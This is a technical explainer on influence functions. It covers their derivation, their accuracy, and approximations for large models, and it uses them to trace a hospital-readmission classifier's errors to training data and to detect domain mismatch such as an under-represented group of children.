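# Using influence functions to trace misclassifications to training data and detect domain mismatch

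## What does it mean to trace a model's error to its training data?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how much one training example contributed to a machine-learning model's error on one case. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points that distort a fitted line. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to models with millions of parameters, often to look for the training examples responsible for an error. These examples are sometimes mislabelled. They can also be a sign that the training data as a whole differ from the data the model is used on, which researchers call domain mismatch.

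### A model that predicts readmission

A supervised classifier learns from cases whose categories are already known, then assigns categories to new ones. A typical task is predicting which patients will return to hospital soon after going home, so that the hospital could follow them up more closely. In *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) built a dataset of almost 70,000 admissions of patients with diabetes, from ten years of records at 130 US hospitals and health networks. Each record holds features of the admission, such as the patient's age, the main diagnosis, the length of the stay and where the patient went afterwards, along with a label showing whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. About 9% were. Labelled records that the model learns from are training examples, and those kept back to check the model are test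 examples.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models for predicting readmission. It multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The multipliers are the model's parameters, and training searches for good values for them. Koh and Liang (2017) fitted such a model to 20,000 of these patients, with 127 features each, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that brought influence functions into modern machine learning. A neural network has far more parameters, arranged in layers, but it learns from labelled examples in much the same way.

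Whether a value is good depends on the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one example. In logistic regression the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a patient who came back, the loss is 0.11 if the model had put the risk at 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%. Training lowers the average loss over all the training examples.

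Training lowers the loss using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The training algorithm repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the opposite direction. Each patient has their own gradient and so pulls the parameters in a particular direction, strongly if the model is doing badly on that patient and weakly if it is doing well. At the end of successful training these pulls cancel out, so the average gradient is zero, although hardly any individual gradient is. Removing one patient makes the parameters settle at slightly different values, which changes the predictions for other patients.

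An influence score estimates how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more or less in training. A training example is harmful to a test example if removing it would lower the loss on that test example, and helpful if removing it would raise the loss. Papers use different sign conventions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives harmful examples positive scores, while the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives positive scores to helpful ones, so "harmful" and "helpful" are less ambiguous than "positive" and "negative". A harmful example can be correct data. For example, it may be an accurate record of one patient that worsens the model's prediction for another.

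### Four ways for the data to differ

Koh and Liang define domain mismatch as a training distribution that does not match the test distribution. A distribution here is how often each combination of features and label occurs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classifies mismatches by which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a readmission model on mostly young patients and then use it in a district where most patients are old. An 80-year-old with a given record has the same risk of readmission in both places, but the training data included few 80-year-olds.

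Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, Koh and Liang's training set was balanced between readmitted and other patients, but only about 9% of the patients in the original records were readmitted. If a model trained on the balanced set were used without adjustment in the hospitals those records came from, its predicted probabilities of readmission would be far too high. By Bayes' rule, a patient it scores at 50% would have a real risk of about 9%.

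Concept shift means that the same record now goes with a different outcome. Butler and colleagues give revised treatment protocols as a cause. If a hospital starts sending nurses to visit heart patients at home, a record that used to signal a likely return to the hospital no longer does. Definitions can change too. When doctors replaced one set of criteria for sepsis with another, the label began to apply to a different group of patients.

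In the remaining form, a subgroup is scarce in the training data or missing from it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) calls scarcity "attribute imbalance" and treats complete absence as a separate, harder problem, because the model must generalise to a subgroup it was not trained on. This form is often also a covariate shift, but it deserves separate treatment because the harm is concentrated on a few people and barely affects average performance.

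Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, which moved models between three Dutch hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within seven days. Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not (50% is guessing). One hospital, Maasstad in Rotterdam, performs no cardiac surgery. When its model was tested at a second hospital, it scored 7.5 percentage points below that hospital's own model on cardiac surgery patients, but only 0.9 points below on all other patients.

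Children are one such subgroup in much of medicine. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 180 public datasets and found that children made up less than 1% of patients where ages were available. They then trained models on adult chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts. Among healthy children under 11, false alarms were more frequent at younger ages, which is consistent with children's hearts being larger relative to their chests.

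Real mismatches usually combine more than one type, and Butler and colleagues think this is normal in healthcare. They also use an invented example to show that knowing two datasets differ is not enough. A sepsis model works well at the hospital that built it but fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives some training patients more weight so that the mix resembles the new hospital's. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that produces different readings for the same patient. The right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

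### Why the usual accuracy check misses them

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and report accuracy on the part they set aside. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but it can't detect a domain mismatch, because a random sample of the training hospital's patients has the same mix of ages, readmission rate, treatment habits and missing subgroups as the rest.

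The loss in performance appears only when researchers test a model elsewhere, and few do. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, of which only 84 tested a model at a new hospital. AUROC fell by 3.7 points on average in those tests, and by more than 5 points in about half of them. The review left out readmission models, but *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports similar losses, of roughly 1 to 10 points, for readmission models transferred between two US hospital datasets.

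Even when the test data come from the right population, the wrong measure can make a model look better than it is. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two years of emergency visits to one Australian hospital and followed it through the next six. Its AUROC averaged 87.5%, slightly above the figure from training, but its forecast of the beds needed each day, almost exact at first, was off by 7.4 beds on average. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities had drifted. Averages can also hide errors in small groups. If a subgroup makes up 1% of patients and the model gets every one of them wrong, overall accuracy can still be 99%.

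### From an error to a hypothesis about the data

Influence scores enter once someone has noticed errors of this kind and wants to know where they come from. The work has five steps.

1. Collect labelled errors from the target population, meaning the patients on whom the hospital will actually use the model. Errors from the developer's own held-out data won't do, for the reasons above. True labels also take time to arrive. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside Stanford's medical records, stores each prediction and later checks the record to see whether the patient returned within 30 days.
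2. Score every training example against those errors. The direct way is leave-one-out retraining, in which one removes a single example, trains the model again and measures the difference. With 20,000 patients that means 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the same differences from the one model already in hand.
3. Read the top of the ranking. Somebody who knows the field looks at the most harmful and the most helpful examples and asks what they have in common.
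4. Form a hypothesis about the data. The hypothesis should concern how the training set came to be, and not just the handful of records on the screen. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, lists places to look when a model fails on outside patients: the case mix, the measurement process, the treatments, the definition of the outcome and the pattern of missing values.
5. Test the hypothesis by changing the data and retraining. If the suspected fault really caused the errors, a repair should reduce them on new patients from the target population.

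Suppose a hospital's model raises false alarms for patients discharged to nursing homes. The dozen training patients at the top of the ranking all went to nursing homes and were readmitted within the month. One hypothesis is that the training data contain very few nursing-home patients and that those few were unusually ill. The hospital could test this by adding a few hundred nursing-home patients from its own records, retraining, and counting the false alarms among patients it has not yet used. A second model trained with the same number of randomly chosen extra patients would be a useful comparison, since more data of any kind may help a little.

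The fourth step can produce a plausible explanation based on the top dozen examples, but it doesn't establish the cause of the error. Some examples will rank highest even if the training data match the model's use perfectly. The scores are also estimates, and we can learn little from an estimate for one patient about the effect of replacing several hundred. Koh and Liang could skip retraining in their readmission experiment because they had created the mismatch themselves, but a hospital with an unexplained failure needs to retrain the model.

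### Explanations that point to features instead

Most of the better-known tools for explaining predictions use feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. Influence functions belong to data attribution (also called training data attribution), which divides responsibility among the training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two popular feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, take the trained model as given. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to many different combinations of the others.

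The Dutch study shows the limits of feature methods for diagnosing a mismatch. Dam and colleagues ran SHAP on their models and found that the most important features across them were the level of the blood protein albumin and the use of oxygen therapy. A doctor can check whether that makes medical sense, but those features wouldn't lead anyone to suspect that one of the hospitals had supplied no data on cardiac surgery patients. Koh and Liang draw the same contrast between feature methods, which explain a finished model's predictions, and their own approach, which aims to explain the model itself by tracing it back to its training data.

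Feature explanations are still useful. If a dozen influential patients differ from the rest in ten ways at once, someone has to work out which of those differences affects the model's predictions.

### Origins in robust statistics

The mathematics is much older than this application. In the 1970s, statisticians worried about how easily a few odd observations could spoil an analysis. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the derivative of an estimator (any rule that turns data into a number, such as an average). The derivative shows how far the estimate moves when an observation at a given value gains a little weight. As the observation gets more extreme, this movement grows without limit for the mean but stays small for the median. Koh and Liang trace a similar idea, the infinitesimal jackknife, to work by Louis Jaeckel in 1972.

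*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) presents a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit, the usual method of fitting a line to points. A single outlier can change such a fit greatly. Hammoudeh and Lowd show a set of points close to the line *y* = 2*x*, then add one outlier at *x* = 5 and *y* = 1.2, where the line would give 10. The new best-fitting line is nearly at right angles to the old one. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, by Cook and Weisberg, warns that a fitted model may therefore reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than any general relationship, and that analysts should find those cases before deciding what to do with them. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) for the central formula.

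These were small problems by later standards; one of Cook and Weisberg's examples had 24 observations and 10 parameters. The formula inverts a table of the loss's second derivatives for every pair of parameters, and for a large network that table is too big even to compute. In 2017, Koh and Liang showed that one can get the scores without writing out the table. They also started from a particular wrong prediction and asked which training examples had produced it, whereas Cook had wanted to know which points had an undue effect on the fit.

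The formula is unchanged and still relies on its first users' assumptions that training has reached the true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Logistic regression can meet these conditions with a little care, but neural networks generally don't. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of the method, still gives this as a theoretical reason why the scores may work badly for language models.

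## How is the influence of a training example calculated?

An influence function avoids retraining by using calculus on the trained model alone to compute the effect of a very small change in a training example's weight. It then extrapolates linearly from that effect to estimate what would happen if the example were removed entirely.

### From a change in weight to a change in loss

Let θ be the model's parameters, *L*(*z*, θ) the loss on an example *z*, and *R*(θ) the average loss over the *n* training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise *R*. Suppose one training example *z* gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ, which Koh and Liang derive as follows.

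The gradient, written ∇, is zero at any minimum. At the new minimum this means

∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

Because Δ is small, the first term is close to ∇*R*(θ̂) + *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The old minimum had a gradient of zero, so ∇*R*(θ̂) drops out. In the second term ε is already small, and ignoring Δ there makes almost no difference. That leaves *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

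Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

The example pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and only a little where it curves steeply.

By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes by its own gradient multiplied by Δ. Each training example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/*n*:

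change in test loss if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

A negative result marks a harmful example, and a positive result marks a helpful one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes influence in terms of adding an example instead of removing one. This reverses the sign of the estimate but not its size, because the approximation is linear.

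The derivation assumes that the model is at a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction (strict convexity), which guarantees that the Hessian has an inverse. The average loss must also be twice differentiable for the Hessian to exist, and even a simple model can break this condition. Koh and Liang tried the formula on a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is two straight lines that meet at a kink. The second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the kink, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they smoothed the kink only for the influence calculation, the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.95.

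### What gives an example a high score

In logistic regression the formula is short enough to read term by term. Let *x* be a patient's list of features, and let *y* be +1 for a patient who was readmitted and −1 for one who was not. As before, *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The estimated change in test loss on removing a training patient is then

(1/*n*) · *y*_test *y* · (1 − *p*_test)(1 − *p*) · *x*_testᵀ *H*⁻¹ *x*.

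A simpler way to find relevant training examples is to look for the test example's nearest neighbours. This often means computing the dot product *x*_test · *x*, which multiplies the two feature lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The influence formula contains a version of this product but differs from it in two important ways.

A training patient's influence depends partly on the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the patient's actual outcome. A patient whose outcome the model predicted with 99% confidence gets a factor of 0.01, and one whose outcome it considered very unlikely gets a factor near 1. Outliers therefore have more influence than typical patients with similar features. Two patients with nearly identical features can have very different scores because one of them came back to hospital and the other did not.

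The other difference is the inverse Hessian between the two feature lists, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. In logistic regression, the Hessian is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) *xx*ᵀ over all patients, so curvature is higher along features that many patients have. Changing the weight of a common feature changes the predictions for thousands of patients, and the resulting increase in their total loss limits how far the weight can move. This limit is weaker for a feature that only a few patients share, so those patients can change its weight a lot. Influence scores are therefore promising for finding a subgroup that is scarce in the training data.

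Koh and Liang checked the training-loss factor and the inverse Hessian by removing each in turn, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training-loss factor, many images that should have had almost no influence received large scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful to a test 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative. In fact, many 7s were harmful. One was drawn so differently from the test image that training on it made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

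### Scores for features, and an example's score on itself

When a training patient is influential, it helps to know which part of the record is responsible. Koh and Liang therefore also considered changing a training example instead of removing it. Replacing *z* with an altered version *z*′ is equivalent to moving weight from *z* to *z*′, so the parameters shift by about −(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ (∇*L*(*z*′) − ∇*L*(*z*)). This formula estimates the shift for a change of any size, including a flipped label or a swapped word.

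For a small change in a continuous feature, differentiating once more gives a separate score for every feature of the training example:

−∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇ₓ is the derivative with respect to the features. Divided by *n*, each entry estimates how fast the test loss would rise if that feature of that training example increased. For a feature that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether the patient is a child, a small increase is fictional, and the replacement formula matches the question better.

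Koh and Liang tested these scores by using them to make a classifier of dog and fish photographs misclassify test images. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a training image in the direction that, according to the scores, would raise the loss on one chosen test image, and retrained the top layer after each round. The altered training image looked the same to a person. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction.

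Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss, calculated by using the same example as both the training example and the test example in the formula. When the derivation's conditions hold, removing an example never lowers its own loss, so self-influence, measured as the change in loss after removal, is never negative. It is large when the rest of the data would have led the model to a different answer. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, two groups of researchers independently used self-influence to define how much a model has memorised an example. It needs no separate test examples, so it is useful for finding odd records in a dataset, but it can't connect those records to a particular error.

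### Four children, worked by hand

The following example takes its numbers of children from Koh and Liang's readmission experiment but uses a simpler model. The model has two features, one marking children and one marking adults, each with its own weight. It has no shared intercept and no penalty on large weights. The adults therefore don't affect the weight for children, so every adult's influence on a child is exactly zero.

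The training data contain four children, of whom three were readmitted. Training sets the weight for children to log 3, or about 1.10, which gives each child a 0.75 probability of readmission. The gradient of the loss with respect to this weight is −0.25 for each readmitted child and +0.75 for the one who was not. These gradients sum to zero, as they should at a minimum. Each child adds 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the curvature, for a total of 0.75. The Hessian's entry for this weight is that total divided by *n*, so the factor 1/*n* cancels and the number of adults doesn't matter.

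For a test child who was not readmitted, the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.386, and its gradient is 0.75. If one readmitted child is removed from the training data, the formula gives a predicted change in this loss of 0.75 × (−0.25) ÷ 0.75 = −0.25. The other predictions are calculated the same way, and retraining gives the true values.

| Training children removed | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
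|---|---|---|
| One who was readmitted | −0.25 | −0.288 |
| The one who was not readmitted | +0.75 | infinite |
| All three who were readmitted | −0.75 | −1.386 |

Removing one readmitted child from the training data leaves three children, two of whom were readmitted, and the test loss falls to −log(1/3) = 1.099. Removing the child who was not readmitted instead leaves only readmitted children, so training increases the weight without limit. A penalty on large weights, which most real models have, would keep the weight finite. Removing all three readmitted children makes the predicted risk and the test loss approach zero.

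The scores in the table all have the right sign and rank the patients correctly, with the child who was not readmitted mattering most, then the three children who were, then the adults. The sizes of the scores are inaccurate, and in one case useless. The scores can still help someone diagnose an error, because the ranking shows whose records to read, but they are not accurate enough to predict how much a repair will help.

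The example also shows how correct data can look suspicious. The self-influence of each readmitted child is 0.25² ÷ 0.75, or about 0.08, while that of the child who stayed well is 0.75² ÷ 0.75 = 0.75, nine times as much. An analyst who deleted the records with the highest self-influence would start with the child who stayed well, which would make the problem worse because that is the only training child who resembles the misclassified test child.

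### Why the sizes are wrong

The formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, but removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. If the training set contains four children, removing one takes away a quarter of the resistance to moving the weight for children, and removing three takes away three quarters. Recomputing the Hessian without the removed examples gives a better estimate, known as a Newton step. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues work out the difference for identical examples. If one example supplies a share *h* of the curvature in its own direction, removing *k* copies changes the model's score for a test example (the sum before its conversion into a probability) by 1/(1 − *kh*) times as much as the influence formula predicts.

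For the three readmitted children, *kh* is 3 × 0.25, so the multiplier is 4. The weight for children decreases by 4 instead of 1, the predicted risk falls to about 5%, and the test loss drops by 1.33, close to the true 1.386. The multiplier grows quickly when few similar examples would remain, as is usual for a scarce subgroup.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the correction to one example at a time, dividing its influence on the parameters by 1 − *h*. In logistic regression this adds almost no computation. On five datasets of images, text and sound, the corrected estimates closely followed retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The two agreed when there were far more examples than features. Even in a dataset that large, *h* can be high for a rare group. The readmission data have 127 parameters and 20,000 patients, so the average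 *h* is at most about 0.006, but each of the four children above has an *h* of 0.25. The correction also doesn't fully solve the problem for groups, because it adds up the corrected effects of single removals. For the three readmitted children, this moves the weight by 1.33, still far short of 4. The method's accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples shift the parameters in mostly unrelated directions, but identical children shift them in the same direction.

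Koh, Ang and colleagues also measured how accurate the ranking is on real data. They took five datasets, including the readmission data, and built 1,700 groups of training examples from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They designed the groups to be difficult, for instance by choosing patients who shared a feature or examples with similar gradients. They compared the summed influence of each group with the result of retraining without it. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. The formula generally underestimated the effects, except for the effect of harmful groups on test loss. In that case, a second error can work in the opposite direction, because the formula approximates the loss with a straight line, but the loss flattens out as it approaches zero.

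The mathematics does not guarantee such good rankings. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the formula got the sign of a group's effect wrong, and other data in which its ranking was poor even though each group consisted of copies of one example. They did not explain why the formula works so much better on real data. Their experiments used only logistic regression and its version for several categories, so they don't show whether the rankings would be as good for neural networks.

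### Getting the scores without the inverse Hessian

For the readmission model, the Hessian has about 16,000 entries, and a computer can invert it almost instantly. The work grows quickly with the number of parameters, which *p* now denotes instead of a probability. Building the matrix and inverting it take on the order of *np*² and *p*³ operations, respectively. A network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

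The calculation is possible for larger models partly because the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹ with a vector, not the inverse itself. Koh and Liang compute *s* = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*_test) once for each test example, then score every training example by taking the dot product of *s* with that example's gradient.

The second is that software can multiply the Hessian *H* by a vector *v* without constructing the full matrix. The product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction *v*. A method that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this rate with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient requires. The remaining task is to use such products to multiply a vector by the inverse of *H*.

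Conjugate gradients finds *H*⁻¹*v* by minimising ½*t*ᵀ*Ht* − *v*ᵀ*t* over *t*. Each step needs one product of *H* with a vector. An exact answer takes up to *p* steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that every step goes through all the training data.

Stochastic estimation avoids this by using a series. For a number *a* between 0 and 1, 1/*a* equals 1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + …; with *a* = 0.5, this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The same series gives the inverse of a matrix scaled so that its largest curvature is below 1. The LiSSA algorithm starts with *r* = *v* and repeatedly replaces *r* with *v* + *r* − *Hr*, estimating *Hr* each time from one random training example or a small batch. For a model of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps each. This took fewer Hessian products than there were training images, and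 the scores closely matched the results of retraining.

The series converges slowly in directions where the curvature is low. With *a* = 0.01, it needs about 460 terms to come within 1% of the right answer. Large networks have many such directions, and Grosse and colleagues report that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps. The scaling, batch size and number of steps are also awkward to choose, but *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows how to derive them from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (its steepest curvature) and its trace (the sum of all the curvatures).

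Low curvature is typical of scarce subgroups. In a training set of 20,000 patients, the four children give their weight an average curvature of only 0.75/20,000, or 0.00004. Researchers often add a small constant, called damping, to all curvatures to keep the calculation stable. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network. The same amount here would shrink the children's scores on a test child by a factor of about 270, but would shrink the adults' scores on a test adult by only about 4%. In a model where children and adults also share features, adults could then rank above the children. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping the series early has the same effect as damping, and they found experimentally that the low-curvature directions are essential for good influence estimates.

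### Cheaper approximations of the Hessian

LiSSA repeats its computation for each new test example. Other methods build one simplified Hessian and reuse it for every test example. The crudest keeps only the diagonal, as *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) does for a digit classifier, so storage and computing time grow in proportion to the number of parameters rather than its square. However, a diagonal Hessian ignores interactions between parameters. That is correct in the example of the four children, but if the model had an intercept shared by children and adults, the diagonal would leave out the connection between the two groups.

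A low-rank approximation keeps only the few directions in which the loss curves most. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2021) finds them with Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian (200 times in the paper's experiments) and extracts the main directions from the results. Each gradient then becomes one number per direction kept, and inverting the Hessian only requires dividing each number by the curvature in that direction. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes a version that keeps about 50 directions.

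Arnoldi is much faster than LiSSA. On an image network with 800,000 parameters, Schioppa and colleagues needed 4,900 seconds to compute self-influence scores with a short run of LiSSA. Arnoldi with 100 directions took 1.9 seconds, after about six minutes of preparation, and was nearly as good at finding images with wrong labels. For a network with 300 million parameters, the preparation took 15 hours. They also found that restricting the calculation to a few layers of a translation model, a common shortcut, made the scores much worse at picking out corrupted sentence pairs.

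Researchers disagree about whether it is safe to discard the low-curvature directions. Schioppa and colleagues argue that training mostly moves along the high-curvature ones, and that dividing by a tiny curvature magnifies any error in estimating it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the low-curvature directions should be kept. However, Schioppa and colleagues tested their method by looking for corrupted examples, while Wang and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of retraining, which is closer to what someone tracing an error needs. A method that keeps only the 50 highest-curvature directions could also leave out the one that separates children from adults.

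EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps information about every direction but simplifies how the directions relate. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It makes four simplifications.

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, and with damping it always has an inverse.
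2. Ignore connections between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
3. Approximate each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each. The price is the assumption that inputs and gradients are independent.
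4. Keep the directions that result, but measure the curvature along each of them again from the data.

Preparing the approximation takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per model, and each new test example then takes little. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the approximation also needs about three times as much extra memory as the layer's parameters take up. Grosse and colleagues found that the scores were about as accurate as LiSSA's and that the inverse step was orders of magnitude faster.

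LiSSA becomes more accurate the longer it runs, whereas the error in EK-FAC is fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that this error depends only on how well EK-FAC estimates the curvatures, and that it is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their proof assumes that EK-FAC has found the right directions. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that the fourth step does not correct wrong directions. In tests on small networks, they found that more accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and that most of the error came from the curvatures that the fourth step corrects. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC to speed up the series behind LiSSA. Their method needs hundreds of steps, while LiSSA may need thousands.

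The last step still requires computing a gradient for every training example. For a language model, a full search would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues sometimes searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the test text, but this misses influential passages with different wording. They also compressed the vector *s* for each test example, so that hundreds fit in memory and a single pass through the training data covers them all. With ordinary influence functions, the computation grows with each error traced. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that leave-one-out retraining uses the same retrained models for every test example, so it can be faster when there are enough errors to trace.

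## What happened when the method was first used to find a domain mismatch?

In 2017, Koh and Liang used the readmission model, which is small enough not to need these approximations, to test whether influence scores could expose a domain mismatch. They created the mismatch by deleting patients from the training set, then checked whether the scores revealed it.

### Twenty deleted children

Only 24 of the 20,000 training patients were children under 10, and three of them were readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who were not readmitted, which raised the readmission rate among children in the training data from 12.5% (3 of 24) to 75% (3 of 4). A logistic regression trained on the remaining records misclassified many of the children in the test set.

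Koh and Liang first examined the model's weights, which is a common check. One of the 127 features marks whether the patient is a child. An unusually large weight on it would have been a warning, but 14 other features had larger weights.

They then randomly picked a test child whom the model had misclassified and calculated every training patient's influence on that child's loss. Each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient. The child who had not returned to hospital was strongly helpful, and the three who had were strongly harmful. Koh and Liang also calculated scores for the individual features of these four records, and the feature marking children contributed significantly to the size of their influence. The four records' outcomes and shared feature would be enough for an analyst to suspect that the training data misrepresent children.

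### Why the weight looked normal

A penalty on large weights would explain why the first check failed. Koh and colleagues reused these data in 2019 and chose the penalty by cross-validation, trying several strengths and keeping the one that best predicted held-out records. The penalty they chose adds 2.2 times the square of each weight to the total loss. The 2017 paper doesn't give its own penalty, but the 2019 value shows how a penalty of that size affects the simplified model from the previous section, in which children have their own weight.

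| Children in training | Weight for children | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 24, of whom 3 came back | −0.90 | 29% |
| The 4 left, of whom 3 came back | 0.19 | 55% |

The deletion pushes the predicted risk above one half, so the model misclassifies children who stay well. But it also moves the weight closer to zero, because four patients are too few to overcome the penalty. Someone scanning for large weights would therefore be less likely to notice children after the deletion. The penalty is also consistent with the narrow range of 30 to 40. It reduces the influence of the child who stayed well from three times that of each of the others to only 1.2 times.

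The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that high influence scores alone reveal a mismatch. In the simplified model, removing one readmitted child after the deletion lowers the loss on a healthy test child by an estimated 0.046. With all 24 children in the training data, the figure is 0.022, about half as much. The model trained on all 24 would misclassify a test child who was readmitted, and for that test child each readmitted training child has a score of 0.054. Children would therefore probably dominate the ranking for another child even without the deletion, because there are so few of them among 20,000 patients. The evidence of a mismatch is in the outcomes of the top-ranked children, which an analyst can judge only by knowing how often children are readmitted elsewhere. Koh and Liang did not report the scores from a model trained on all 24 children, which would have shown how much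 of the gap between the children and everyone else came from the deletion.

### The same idea with decision trees

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) adapted the experiment to a different kind of model. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stay lasted more than five days, until each patient reaches an endpoint called a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it. The model adds up the numbers from a patient's leaves and converts the sum into a probability.

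The usual influence formula needs parameters that change smoothly as the data change. The questions in a tree change abruptly. If one patient is given slightly more weight, a question either stays the same or switches to a different one. Because the leaf values do change smoothly, Sharchilev and colleagues hold the questions fixed and let only those values change.

LeafRefit and LeafInfluence are two ways to measure a training patient's influence. LeafRefit removes the patient, recalculates the leaf values in every tree, and measures the change in test loss. LeafInfluence is closer to the original influence function because it takes the derivative of the test loss with respect to the patient's weight.

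The derivative has a simple form in the first tree. Let *g* and *h* be the first and second derivatives of a patient's loss with respect to the model's running total, and let *w* be the patient's weight. One standard rule sets the value of a leaf to

*f* = −Σ*w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ,

where the sums cover the training patients in that leaf. Giving patient *i* more weight changes this value at the rate

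∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ = −(*g*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ*f*) / Σ*w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ.

The numerator is roughly the pull that the patient still exerts once the leaf's value is set. The denominator is the total curvature in the leaf, which serves as the Hessian, so a patient who shares a leaf with few others can change its value a lot. Later trees add another term, because the change in the first tree shifts the running total of everyone in that leaf, which alters their *g* and *h* in the second tree, and so on through the sequence. Tracing all these effects is slow, so Sharchilev and colleagues offer faster versions that trace only the few leaves in each tree where predictions have changed most.

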